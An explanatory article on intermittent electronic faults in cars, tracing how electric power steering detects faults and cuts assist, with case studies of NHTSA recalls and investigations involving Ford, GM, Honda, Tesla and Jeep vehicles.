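# Intermittent electronic faults in modern cars and what they mean for autonomous driving

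## Which parts of a car depend on electronics, and what is an intermittent fault?

An intermittent electronic fault is a fault in a car's sensors, wiring, computers or software that comes and goes without being repaired. For example, the steering may become heavy in a bend, then return to normal after the driver restarts the car. Such faults matter more than they did a generation ago because electronics are now involved in almost everything a car does. In most current cars, the accelerator pedal is a sensor, and a computer calculates how far to open the throttle or how much current to send to an electric motor. Most brakes still use hydraulic pressure, but a computer can apply or release them on individual wheels to stop a skid. A computer also triggers the airbags. Lane following, automatic braking and cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead run on software.

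The small computers that do this work are called electronic control units, or ECUs. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes the traditional layout, in which each ECU has one function and its own software, so manufacturers added features by adding ECUs. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey of car architectures, reports more than 100 ECUs in the most advanced cars. A 2021 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Software Is Eating the Car*, reports 150 or more in a car like the BMW 7 Series and close to 100 even in cheap models.

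Counts of lines of code are much less reliable. De Schutter and Serughetti (2025), in *Synopsys Bold Prediction*, give modern vehicles 300 million lines, compared with a few thousand lines and a single ECU in a 1977 Oldsmobile, the first car with a microprocessor. Synopsys sells design tools to the car industry, so it has an interest in large numbers. A speaker in the National Academies' *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017) said cars of that time had more than 10 million lines, but the IEEE Spectrum article gave a figure of 100 million for premium cars about six years earlier. The two figures presumably count different things, since the amount of software in cars did not fall by nine tenths in between. The number of ECUs is a more reliable figure, but it is also becoming a poor guide to complexity because manufacturers have begun to merge many small ECUs into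 a few powerful central computers.

### One steering command

When a driver turns the wheel of a car with electric power steering (EPS), a motor adds force to the driver's. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, traces this process in a typical EPS car.

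When the driver turns the steering wheel, the steering column mechanically carries the twist down to the rack and pinion, a gear that converts rotation into a sideways push on the front wheels. At the same time, electronic sensors send readings to the steering ECU. A torque sensor measures how hard the driver is twisting, and an angle sensor measures how far and how fast the steering wheel has turned. The ECU also needs the car's speed, since parking takes far more assistance than cruising on a motorway. In the design that Becker and colleagues analysed, the speed comes from a separate computer that manages braking and stability.

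The speed reading arrives over a network. *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026) explains that most cars have several: a Controller Area Network (CAN) links the drivetrain and safety systems, and simpler networks link neighbouring ECUs. The steering ECU uses all its inputs to calculate how much force to add, then commands that force from the motor. The motor acts on the column through gears and sends its position back to the ECU.

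A steering command can also start in software. A lane-centring system sends its request to the steering ECU, which reconciles it with the driver's input and uses the same motor to turn the wheels. The motor supplies part of the force when the driver is steering and all of it when the driver's hands are slack.

A typical hydraulic power steering system of the 1990s needed no sensors or software for its basic function, though some expensive models used electronics to vary the assistance with speed. The engine drove a pump continuously, even when nobody was steering. When the steering column twisted, it opened a valve that let pressurised fluid push the rack one way or the other. *Design & Safety Considerations for Electrical Power Steering (EPS) Systems* (2010) lists the fuel saved by removing the pump among the chief advantages of electric power steering.

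Hydraulic steering also failed. Hoses leaked, pumps wore out, and a loose or wet belt could slip and make the wheel heavy for a moment, which is a mechanical intermittent fault. But a mechanic can see a leak or a worn belt, whereas a voltage that dips for a few thousandths of a second leaves no trace unless a computer records it.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers give "failure", "error" and "fault" different meanings, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. Much of the field follows the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error,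 so the term still applies when nobody ever finds a broken part.

Corrosion on a pin in the torque sensor's plug is a fault. While the pin still makes contact, the fault is dormant and the car steers normally. When a pothole shakes the plug and contact breaks for an instant, the steering ECU holds a false torque reading, which is an error. If the program rejects the reading and waits for the next one, the error disappears without the driver noticing. If the program acts on the reading or shuts the motor off in response, the driver feels the steering change, and that change is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, the system may never use the bad value or may overwrite it first.

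Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure also depends on how much of the car is under discussion. The guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 26262, treat the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system that contains it. A dead torque sensor is therefore a failure to the sensor's manufacturer but a fault to the manufacturer of the steering system. The guidelines also separate random hardware faults from systematic faults, which come from a mistake in design or specification. Every software fault is systematic and is present in each copy of the program from the start. Different causes can produce the same failure at the level of the whole car, so a driver's report that the steering went heavy does not identify what broke.

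### Permanent, transient and intermittent

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a burnt-out light bulb, stays until somebody repairs it. A transient fault is a one-off disturbance that leaves no damage. For example, a particle of radiation can flip one bit in a car's memory chip, and the error disappears when the program writes new data there.

An intermittent fault comes and goes, like the flicker of a lamp with a loose plug. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows ISO 26262, lists typical sources such as a component about to break down, a malfunction inside a switch, and irregular timing, which can result from the design.

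Software can also fail intermittently, even though a program does not corrode or work loose. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". A rare combination of internal conditions and outside requests triggers them, and engineers have great trouble reproducing them. To the driver, such a bug can look exactly like a loose connector.

The term "intermittent" is not used uniformly. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to both transient physical faults and elusive design faults, because the two show up in similar ways. The narrower meaning, a fault that returns because something is still wrong with the part or the program, is more useful for cars because it bears directly on repair. With such a fault there is still something to fix, even if the car is behaving perfectly when it reaches the workshop, whereas a transient fault may leave nothing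 to fix. A single episode is seldom enough to tell the two apart.

An intermittent signal can also be dangerous. Becker and colleagues examined how each steering function might go wrong by applying seven deviations to it, one of which was "intermittent". They identified intermittent torque sensing as a possible cause of unintended sideways movement, which is a worse hazard than heavy steering. The analysis was done on paper and deliberately left out the protections a real design would contain, so it shows what engineers have to guard against but not how often it happens.

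### Fault codes and safe states

An ECU checks itself and its inputs as it runs. The vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and goes into a safe state. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong or whether the problem will still be there a second later.

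When a self-check fails, the ECU may store a fault code, which mechanics can read later. Many codes are standardised across the industry, and Becker and colleagues found 140 on the standard list that relate to electric power steering. A code records which check failed, but the fault may have started in a different part of the car.

An ignition cycle is the period from switching the car on to switching it off. It matters because computers commonly test themselves and start afresh at power-up. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, distinguishes soft failures, which a reset can clear, from hard failures, which leave permanent damage. After a hard failure, the system has to stay in a safe state until it is repaired, unless something compensates for the damage. A driver who pulls over and restarts the car may well get the steering back, but restarting doesn't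 fix a loose connection that caused the failure.

A safe state is the condition a system enters after detecting a fault so that the fault does no harm. The system doesn't have to switch off. For electric steering, *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, lists restricting assistance to low speeds and removing it altogether as safe states, each with a warning to the driver.

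A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when it detects a fault, often by switching itself off. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a first fault, which usually requires duplicate parts. In ordinary electric steering, a steel shaft still joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the system can be fail-safe at modest cost as long as there is a driver to turn the wheels by muscle alone.

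### Who has to respond

How far the assumption holds depends on the level of automation. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts cars into levels from 0 to 5. The only difference between the levels that matters in a breakdown is who has to deal with it.

- At Levels 0, 1 and 2 it is the human driver, immediately. At Level 2 the software may be both steering and controlling speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and take over at once. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance.
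- At Level 3 it is still the human, though only after a warning and a reasonable interval, and the car has to go on driving itself until then.
- At Levels 4 and 5 it is the car. If no human takes over, the system must bring itself to a stable stop, the minimal risk condition. A Level 4 car drives itself only in certain conditions, a Level 5 car in all of them.

At Level 3 and above, the software that drives the car is called an automated driving system. A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat is Level 4.

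### Complaints, investigations and recalls

Much of the public evidence about steering faults comes from how the United States polices vehicle defects. When Becker and colleagues wrote in 2018, no US federal standard set a minimum performance for steering systems. The two standards that covered steering dealt with injuries caused by steering parts in a crash. Steering problems therefore tend to emerge after the cars are on sale.

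Any owner can send NHTSA a complaint, and the agency publishes complaints without verifying them first. If a pattern emerges, its defects office can open a preliminary evaluation and then a deeper engineering analysis, requesting records from the manufacturer and sometimes testing parts. An investigation may end with or without a recall. A manufacturer that concludes its cars have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. Most recalls start with the manufacturer's decision, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA, which rarely issues formal recall orders.

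The number of complaints depends on publicity as well as on failures, and one owner's account rarely establishes a cause. A recall total covers every car that might have the defect, and the manufacturer's estimate of how many actually have it is often far smaller.

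## Why does electric power steering switch itself off?

Electric power steering switches itself off because a motor strong enough to help the driver turn the wheels can also turn them when the driver doesn't want it to. When a signal that controls the motor looks wrong, the steering ECU usually cuts the motor's power. The driver can still steer through the mechanical shaft, and although the steering is heavy, this is less dangerous than unwanted steering by the motor. In several Ford models from 2008 to 2013, worn sensors and poor connections triggered this shutdown in thousands of cars. Public records from the resulting recalls describe in detail how a fault lasting a fraction of a second can make the steering heavy for the rest of a trip.

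### The control loop

Ford's *Electronic Power Assist Steering (EPAS) System*, the workshop manual for the 2011 and 2012 Explorer, describes several checks in the loop from torque sensor to steering ECU to motor and back. Before assisting the steering, the ECU checks that it has battery power. It also reads the engine speed and the state of the charging system from the car's network, because the motor needs an adequate supply of current.

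The torque sensor sends two signals. When the driver turns left, the left signal rises and the right one falls, and turning right does the opposite. The ECU uses the pair to determine which way to spin the motor. The pair also makes some faults easy to detect, because a broken wire usually changes one signal without an opposite change in the other. The Explorer has no separate sensor for the steering wheel's angle, so the ECU calculates it from the motor's position. Every ten milliseconds, another computer sends its own steering-angle count for comparison.

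Drivers need the most assistance when parking because they have to turn the tyres of a stationary car against the friction of the road. At higher speeds they need only small turns of the wheel, and less assistance gives them a better feel of the road. Losing assistance therefore matters most at parking speeds and in slow turns, and almost all the crashes in Ford's recalls happened in those conditions.

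### Why designers prefer a dead motor

If a torque sensor reads backwards, the motor pushes right when the driver turns left. When the driver pulls harder to the left, the sensor registers a harder turn to the right, and the motor pushes harder to the right. Becker and colleagues use a reversed torque reading as their example of a malfunction that can make a car move sideways unintentionally. Their definition of that hazard also covers a car that turns further or faster than the driver asked.

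An ECU with a bad torque reading cannot reliably determine what the driver wants. Any force it commanded could steer the car somewhere the driver did not choose, so it commands none. The driver then has to work harder, but the car still goes where the steering wheel points. A motor pushing the wrong way would be more dangerous, because the driver would have to notice the problem and overpower the motor, and at motorway speed a small movement of the wheels can carry the car out of its lane before that happens.

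Many faults reduce the steering assistance without shutting it off completely. The Explorer has a reduced-assist mode for problems such as an overheated ECU or an abnormal battery voltage. This mode fixes the assistance at one level whatever the speed, so the steering feels heavy in a car park and lighter than usual on a fast road. NHTSA's *Electric power steering failure* (2015), which closed an investigation of a similar system in the Ford Fusion, lists 29 possible fault codes. Many of them only reduce assistance, such as those for a voltage below 10.7 volts or an ECU temperature above 105 °C. If the speed signal disappears, the system uses a default speed and keeps working. The Explorer switches to manual steering when it detects a fault that Ford considers critical to safety, or when a lesser fault has persisted for a set number of ignition cycles.

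Restoring the assistance can be dangerous too. In 2018 General Motors recalled 1,015,918 pickups and large SUVs because the power steering could cut out and then suddenly return, according to The Truth About Cars' *GM Recalls a Million Pickups and SUVs Amid Flurry of Accident Reports* (2018). GM's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Safety Recall 18289* states that the loss and return typically happen within one second, mostly in slow turns. A driver who has just pulled hard against a heavy wheel may turn too far when the motor comes back. This is a good reason to keep the motor off after a serious fault until the driver has stopped and restarted the car, as Ford did in the Escape.

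### The worn sensor in the Ford Escape

In May 2014 Ford recalled 2008 to 2011 model-year Escape and Mercury Mariner SUVs (NHTSA recall 14V-284). NHTSA's *Electric power steering assist failure* (2015) puts the number of cars at 740,878. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2018), which rejected an owner's complaint about the repair, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

The Escape's torque sensor used conductive surfaces that touched each other to measure how hard the driver turned the wheel. Drivers spend most of their time going nearly straight ahead, so the surfaces wore out around that position. The wear added random electrical noise to the reading, and sometimes the signal dropped out. Early in the production of 2011 models, Ford switched to a sensor with lubricated surfaces to slow the wear.

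Drivers often felt the noise before it caused a shutdown, because it could make the steering wheel shake. This shaking, which carmakers call "dither", was most obvious when the car was idling with the wheel resting on the worn patch. Ford told NHTSA that the motor's input during dither was limited to about 2 newton-metres. That is roughly the pull of a one-kilogram weight hung from the rim of the steering wheel, which a driver can easily resist.

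If the signal got bad enough, the ECU stored fault code B2278 and shut off the assist immediately. There was no chime or warning light, so the shaking was the only advance notice a driver might get. The table shows how the Escape responded to its main steering faults before the recall.

| Code | Fault | Response | When assist came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| C195C | Low voltage, about 11 V | Reduced assist | When the voltage recovered, during the same trip |
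| B1317 | Voltage above 16 V | Assist faded to zero | When the voltage recovered, during the same trip |
| B1318 | Voltage above 18 V or down to about 9 V | Assist removed | When the voltage recovered, during the same trip |
| B1342 | ECU failed an internal test | Assist removed | At the next start, if the fault had gone |
| B2277 | Motor failure | Assist removed | At the next start, if the fault had gone |
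| B2278 | Torque sensor failure | Assist removed | At the next start, if the fault had gone |

The last column explains much of what drivers reported. The steering recovered by itself after a voltage fault, but after a torque sensor fault it stayed heavy until the driver switched the car off and on again, even if the sensor had gone back to normal a moment later. Until the restart, the Escape treated a sensor that had briefly lost contact like one that had broken permanently.

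A driver might be on a straight road, with the steering wheel at the position where the sensor is worn, when the signal drops out briefly. The ECU stores B2278 and the motor stops. The driver may not notice, because the car needs little assistance at that speed. Minutes later, the driver slows for a junction, starts to turn and finds the wheel unexpectedly heavy. The driver pulls over and restarts the car. The signal happens to be clean at that moment, so the ECU finds no fault and turns the assist back on. The sensor is still worn, so the same thing can happen the next day.

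Owners of other Ford models described the same pattern. In *2011 - 2018 Explorer Power Steering Issue*, a thread on Ford Explorer Forums, the owner of a 2011 Explorer reported losing power steering and getting it back by restarting the car. The owner then drove straight to a dealer, who estimated the repair at more than $2,600.

A brief fault also leaves only a temporary record. The Escape's ECU erased each steering code after 64 ignition cycles, or 16 days for a car started four times a day. If the fault doesn't return in that time, a mechanic who connects a diagnostic tool will find no record of it.

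### Ford's software remedy

Most Escapes got new software and kept their old sensor. Ford's instructions to dealers, *Safety Recall 14S05* (2014), based the repair on the codes in the ECU's memory. If none of the three codes at the bottom of the table was there, the dealer reprogrammed the steering ECU and the instrument panel, which Ford timed at 0.3 hours. A car with only the torque sensor code got a new sensor, and one with the motor code or the internal-test code got a whole new steering column. By August 2017 dealers had repaired about 79 percent of the recalled cars, and only about 2.8 percent of those repairs had involved new parts.

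The new software tolerates more noise before it registers a fault. When the noise passes the new limit, the ECU stores B2278, sounds a chime and shows a warning, but keeps the assist on until the driver switches the car off. If the fault is still there or has got worse at the next start, the ECU may withhold assist, again with a warning. The driver then discovers the heavy steering while still parked and can decide whether to drive. Driver tests by Transport Canada had found that surprise accounts for much of the danger.

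The revised software partly reverses the original design, which stopped the motor as soon as the torque signal became doubtful. It keeps using a doubtful signal for the rest of the trip, possibly for hours. This is reasonable as long as the noise can shake the steering wheel but not steer the car. The published support for that condition is Ford's figure of 2 newton-metres, which NHTSA quoted without reporting a measurement of its own. Crash reports after the repair give no sign that continuing to use the signal caused problems, and they suggest that the immediate shutdown was more cautious than necessary for this fault.

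The change was also narrow. Ford described it as applying to a single torque sensor fault, and none of the recall documents mentions a change for motor failures or failed ECU internal tests. Either of those faults also removed the assist immediately, as the table shows.

Because dealers chose the repair by fault code, an owner whose steering had failed in the spring but worked since could bring in a car with no stored codes in the autumn and receive only the software update. Some steering faults may never leave a readable code. In 2011, Anderson, an engineer at Ford's Chicago assembly plant, made notes on a steering gear that a dealer had removed from an Explorer. According to the notes, the Explorer had lost steering assist intermittently, there were no codes and no communication with the unit, and a new gear fixed the problem. The Explorer's system differs from the Escape's, so the notes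 don't show that Escapes failed in this way, but they do show that Ford had met steering failures without codes before it designed the recall.

### The owner whose steering failed 65 days later

On 1 November 2014 a dealer installed the new software in a 2008 Escape. The car's steering failed 65 days later, on 5 January 2015, and the owner described heavy shaking and a loss of power steering. The dealer read code B2277 and replaced the steering column at her expense, which NHTSA put at about $1,000. Ford would have paid for the replacement if the same code had been in the car's memory in November.

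A question-and-answer sheet in Ford's instructions told dealers to advise customers that they would have to pay for a new sensor or column after the software update. When NHTSA asked why the parts were free on the day of the recall repair but not afterwards, Ford replied that it had replaced them "to better manage customer expectations". Ford considered the software alone enough to deal with the safety problem, and the free parts a courtesy to owners whose cars already showed a fault when they brought them in.

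In February 2015 the owner petitioned NHTSA to hold a hearing and order a better remedy. In the petition, DP15-001, the owner argued that the software update had not fixed the defect. The owner suggested that Ford either knew the ECU could fail intermittently without always storing a code, or had caused or hastened the failures with the update. The owner also cited at least 20 others who had described the same experience online.

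NHTSA took more than three years to decide. It found 632 complaints, dating from August 2014 to the end of 2017, about steering problems in Escapes and Mariners that had already had the recall repair. That is roughly one complaint for every 900 repaired cars, though many owners with a problem never write to a regulator. Most of the complaints were too vague to identify a cause. Among the 195 that named a faulty part, the most common was still the torque sensor, which had prompted the recall, with 143 complaints, followed by the ECU with 46 and the motor with 6.

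According to sales of replacement parts, fewer than 10 percent of all 2008 to 2011 Escapes and Mariners had needed a new sensor or column for a reason that could involve the torque sensor by the end of 2017, when the cars were 6 to 11 years old. NHTSA considered this low. In other investigations that had led to power steering recalls, it had projected failure rates of 16 to 68 percent after ten years. But recall repairs accounted for only about a quarter of the sensor kits and columns sold after June 2014, so many owners presumably paid for the parts themselves.

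NHTSA also divided the alleged crashes according to whether the car had received the recall repair.

| | Before the repair | After the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with evidence of collision repairs | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Crashes without such evidence | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| All alleged crashes | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Alleged injuries | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The fall from 15 crashes to 7 is weak evidence because the two periods differ in length. Many of these cars had been on the road for five or six years before the recall, whereas no car had run the new software for more than about three and a half years. Publicity about the recall may also have prompted more owners to report minor incidents. The difference in severity is more convincing. All ten injuries happened in cars without the repair, and the only crash in a repaired car with evidence of damage was a parking-lot collision that cost $1,100 to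 fix. The numbers are very small, but they fit the expectation that a driver who gets a warning is less likely to have a serious crash.

In June 2018 NHTSA denied the petition, mainly because Ford had defined the defect as a loss of assist while driving, caused by the noisy torque sensor, and the new software prevented that. A driver who starts the car without assist feels it immediately and can compensate. The agency also noted that B2277 is the code for a motor failure, so the owner's car may have had another fault instead of, or as well as, the one covered by the recall. US law lets a manufacturer choose the remedy. NHTSA doesn't approve remedies in advance, and it has no authority over who pays for a repair once the safety risk has gone.

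NHTSA called the owner's frustration understandable and agreed that these sensors failed more often than they would have without the wear. It found no sign that the software was causing a new kind of failure, since the data showed no significant trend in any other part of the steering. The evidence supports the agency's view of the crash risk. But the owner was right that the recall left a sensor of the same design in most of the cars, where it could keep wearing out.

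### The Explorer and the Fusion

Ford filed a second steering recall, 14V-286, on the same day in May 2014. It covered 179,027 Explorers from the 2011 to 2013 model years. NHTSA's *Electric power steering failure* (2014) attributes most of the failures to an intermittent electrical connection in the steering ECU, which interrupted the signal from the motor position sensor. The ECU then switched off the motor, leaving the driver with manual steering, as in the Escape.

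NHTSA counted 969 complaints and 4,059 warranty claims, with the warranty claims covering about 2.3 percent of the recalled cars. It also found 15 crashes to which loss of steering assist may have contributed. In all of them, the car hit a roadside object at low speed while turning. In one, the driver tried to brake when the wheel became heavy, but pressed the accelerator by mistake and hit a wooden pole at about 15 mph. In another, the driver could not complete a left turn, ran into a shallow ditch and suffered minor injuries.

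Even before the recall, Explorer drivers got a warning when the power assist shut off. Ford's *Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2014), the first bulletin to dealers, describes a chime and a message on the instrument panel. But a warning that comes as the assist shuts off is little use to a driver halfway round a corner. The revised software gives the warning but keeps the assist on for the rest of the drive, much as in the Escape. Ford's documents do not explain how the ECU controls the motor while the position signal is missing.

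Explorer owners got better coverage for later failures than Escape owners. Ford's *Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2019) offers them one free steering gear if a relevant fault code appears within 10 years or 150,000 miles. If dealers had refused a new gear because a car was past those limits, and the car was still waiting for its recall repair at the time, the bulletin told them to repair it or refund the owner. Ford had offered Escape owners no similar extension by the time NHTSA decided the petition in 2018. The software did much the same job in both models, so the owner's complaint was largely about a cost that Ford had chosen to cover for Explorer owners but not Escape owners.

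The Explorer's fault also appeared in other models. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) extended the remedy, including the free steering gear, to 393,623 cars under recall 15V-340, among them the Fusion, the Taurus and several Lincolns. The report traces the bad connection to contamination of the protective coating on the electronics and misaligned pins on a ribbon cable, both manufacturing problems inside the steering gear's motor. Ford and its supplier, TRW Automotive, had started investigating in the summer of 2011 because of an unusual number of warranty repairs on Explorers. TRW corrected its production that autumn, but the cars already on the road were not recalled until 2014 or 2015.

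In its Fusion investigation, NHTSA projected that 8 to 14 percent of the recalled cars would have a steering failure within ten years, against about 1 percent of cars outside the recall that had the same generation of TRW steering but not the manufacturing problems. The steering ECUs in both groups monitored themselves for faults and could shut off the assist, so the difference in failure rates points to the quality of the connections. The software determined what the driver felt when a connection failed.

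The cars outside the recall had failures too, and nobody has fully explained them. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Closing Report* (2024) covers 262,599 Fusions from the 2010 model year. Their ECU can register too much friction in the steering, based on the force needed to move the gear. According to Ford, it then sounds a chime, displays a message and reduces the assist over up to five seconds, and it removes the assist completely at later starts. But of the 718 complaints that NHTSA received in the first stage of the investigation, 598 reported that the assist had failed without warning while the car was moving. NHTSA's engineers could not reproduce the gradual reduction in a test car, and they saw no message and heard no chime.

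NHTSA closed the case in February 2024 with 59 alleged crashes and 23 alleged injuries, most of them minor. It cited the small increase in steering effort in its tests, the falling number of complaints and the age of the cars. Neither NHTSA nor Ford had found a root cause, and the agency noted that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

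## What caused the steering failures reported in 2025 and 2026?

The steering failures reported in 2025 and 2026 had several unrelated causes. In some Hondas and Acuras, the steering hardware was sound, but a software error could switch off the assist. In some Teslas, excessive voltage could damage the circuits that drive the steering motor. Some Jeeps had a poor electrical connection. NHTSA also began investigating unexplained, intermittent steering trouble reported by owners of the Chrysler Pacifica and the Ram ProMaster. Most of these drivers, like the Ford owners, found that the steering wheel suddenly became heavy, but the repairs ranged from a remote software update to a new pump.

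### A wrong number in the Acura RDX

In August 2025 Honda decided to recall the 2025 Acura RDX, an SUV sold under its luxury brand. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025), Honda attributes the defect to one incorrect gain in the steering software. A gain is a multiplier that sets how strongly a system responds to its input. A supplier accidentally set the wrong value while revising the software to meet California's diagnostic rules for idle-stop systems, which turn the engine off while the car is standing still.

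This gain affected "returnability", the tendency of the steering wheel to come back to the centre after a turn. The motor helps it back, and the software calculates how much help to give. The wrong value switched off the power steering only when several conditions coincided:

1. The driver had selected Comfort mode. The gain belongs to the Integrated Dynamics System, which adjusts the car to the chosen driving mode.
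2. The lane-keeping system was active.
3. The driver made a sharp steering input during a turn.
4. The calculated return command then rose above a limit that Honda calls the Safety Barrier.
5. The steering ECU treated the excessive command as a sign of a fault, turned off the assist and lit the warning indicators.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the limit is 10 units and a sharp turn calls for a return command of 8. With a gain of 1, the command stays at 8 and the assist stays on. With a gain of 1.5, the command rises to 12 and the ECU shuts off the assist, although every part of the steering is working. Honda doesn't explain why lane keeping has to be active for this to happen. Lane keeping uses the same motor, so its commands may add to the total or change how the software calculates the return.

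The limit is meant to prevent unwanted steering by the motor, and the check in the RDX detected an excessive command. But a badly chosen number caused the excess, and the ECU responded as it would have to a broken part.

Honda received its first warranty claim in August 2024 and its first complaint that October. On 29 May 2025, an investigation at a dealership identified the driving mode as a possible factor. The fault was easy to miss, because a mechanic who test-drove the car in another mode, or with lane keeping off, might never have lost the assist. By 28 August 2025, when Honda decided on the recall, it had 84 warranty claims and no reports of injuries. The supplier put corrected software into production the next day, and dealers installed it in cars already sold.

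The recall covers 17,330 cars, and Honda estimated that 0.3 percent of them had the defect. That is about 52 cars, fewer than the number of warranty claims Honda had already received, though some cars may have had more than one claim. The percentage is also hard to interpret because a wrong software setting is present in every car with that version of the program, unlike a bad weld, which may affect only a few cars. Honda's estimate makes more sense as a guess at how many drivers would meet the conditions that trigger a shutdown.

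### Honda's larger recall in 2026

Fourteen months later Honda decided on a much larger recall, 26V-721. It covers 635,808 vehicles in the United States: the Acura TLX from model years 2021 to 2025, the Acura MDX from 2022 to 2024 and the Honda Pilot from 2023 to 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Honda Recalling 600,000 US Vehicles Over Steering Assist Software* (2026), a problem in the steering software can trigger a failsafe mode that disables the steering assist. Dealers will reprogram the steering ECU for free. A matching recall in Canada covers nearly 43,000 vehicles, according to Van Wonderen's *More than 42,000 Honda and Acura vehicles recalled in Canada* (2026).

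Honda had received 146 warranty claims and one report of an injury, according to Daily Voice's *Dangerous Steering Problem Prompts Massive Recall Of 635K Hondas, Acuras* (2026). The first report of the problem came in November 2021, but Honda did not conclude that it was a safety defect until 22 October 2026. The recalled Pilots are all from the 2023 model year or later, so Honda presumably built them after that first report.

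A single early report doesn't establish a defect, and this fault was rare. The 146 claims equal about one for every 4,350 vehicles, spread over several years. The RDX had one claim for every 206 cars in about a year, and Honda recalled it within eleven months of the first complaint. A rarer fault affects fewer drivers but gives engineers fewer cases to compare, so a manufacturer can keep building cars with it for longer.

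The trigger in the larger recall is less clear. Daily Voice mentions only "certain driving conditions", but adds that Honda found the failure could happen while the vehicle was travelling straight. The RDX's combination of conditions therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because it included a sharp steering input during a turn. Auto24's *Кермо стає "кам'яним"* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a report by the car site Motor1, attributes the shutdown to software that miscalculates the compensation for road conditions and then raises a critical error.

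That would fit a failure on a straight road. Power steering can apply a small continuous correction when a road slopes to one side, for example, so the driver doesn't have to hold the wheel against the slope. If the correction was wrong, a safety check could reject it even though the driver was barely steering. The only evidence for this explanation is one second-hand sentence, so it is plausible but not established. If it is right, both Honda recalls involve a steering comfort feature that triggered a check for dangerous faults.

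### Overstressed circuits in the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y

Tesla's recall of early 2025, 25V-092, concerned physical damage to electronic parts. It covered 376,241 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 model year. A Reuters report by Soni describes the defect as an overvoltage breakdown, in which excessive voltage can overstress the circuit-board components that drive the steering motor. Tesla had identified 3,012 warranty claims that were or might be related by 10 January 2025, and it knew of no crashes or deaths.

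Tesla said that if the overstress happens while the car is moving, the steering keeps working normally and the driver sees a warning. Once the car stops, the steering assist may fail and stay off when the car moves again. Tesla's *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* states more firmly that the design prevents a loss of assist at any speed above zero.

If that is correct, the design avoids one of the worst situations in the Ford cases, when the wheel became heavy halfway through a turn. It is still less protective than the software Ford later installed, which keeps the assist on until the driver switches the car off. A Tesla driver who stops at a red light could find the steering heavy when pulling away into the junction. The warning gives some notice, provided the driver sees it and understands what will happen at the next stop.

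The claim about standstill comes from Tesla, and the complaints are not enough to confirm or refute it. Soni reports that some owners could not turn the wheel at all, others found it harder to turn, and more than 50 cars were allegedly towed. An owner who couldn't turn the wheel may well have been stationary, because steering without assist is hardest when the car isn't moving. But short complaints often leave out the speed, and a driver who notices the heavy wheel in a bend may not know when the assist stopped.

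In July 2023, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of these cars, PE23-014, after reports of lost steering control. In February 2024 it replaced this with a deeper engineering analysis, EA24-001. Tesla said its recall was voluntary and not a response to either investigation. But NHTSA cited the recall as its reason for closing the engineering analysis in 2026, according to the business news site Quartz. The closure shows that the agency accepted the remedy, but it isn't independent confirmation that the assist never failed while a car was moving.

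Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update, which Quartz describes as aimed at voltage irregularities and stress on the circuit board's components. Software can prevent this kind of damage if it controls the motor so that the voltage stays within safe limits. It can't repair a component that has already failed, so a car that had permanently lost its steering assist would presumably have needed a new part as well.

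### A poor connection in Jeeps

In the 2021 to 2025 Jeep Wrangler and Gladiator, pressurised fluid helps to turn the wheels, as in the hydraulic systems of the 1990s, but an electric motor drives the pump instead of the engine. FCA US, the American company within the Stellantis group that sells Jeep, Chrysler and Ram vehicles, issued recall 26V-363 over this pump. Its instructions to dealers, *Electric Hydraulic Power Steering Pump* (2026), state that the pump's electrical connection may be susceptible to high resistance in about 1,206,961 vehicles.

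High resistance in a connection lowers the voltage that reaches the pump and produces heat. The pump can be left without enough power to assist the driver, and the heat can set fire to nearby material. The voltage lost equals the current times the resistance, and the heat output equals the current squared times the resistance. For example, a current of 50 amperes through 0.05 ohms loses 2.5 volts and gives off 125 watts of heat in a space the size of a plug.

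Jeep owners therefore faced a hazard that owners of the recalled Hondas and Teslas did not. FCA US advised them to park away from buildings and other vehicles until a dealer had done the recall work, which suggests that the connection could overheat even in a parked car. Removing the power assist makes the steering heavy, which can be a reasonably safe response to a steering fault, but it doesn't necessarily stop a bad connection from heating up.

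FCA US stopped dealers from selling affected new vehicles on 11 June 2026 and made the repair available on 9 July. The dealer first connects a diagnostic tool and looks for fault code U0131, which records lost communication with the power steering ECU. If the code is present, the dealer replaces the pump and fits new wiring without further checks. Otherwise the dealer examines the connection by hand:

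- The plug must sit fully in the pump, with its locking clip engaged.
- The plug must stay in place when the dealer pulls on it.
- Each wire must be fully inserted into the plug. A coloured rib on the wire's seal is visible if it isn't.
- The plug and the wiring must show no visible damage.

A vehicle that passes the inspection keeps its original parts. The inspection takes about 0.3 hours, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 hours for a replacement.

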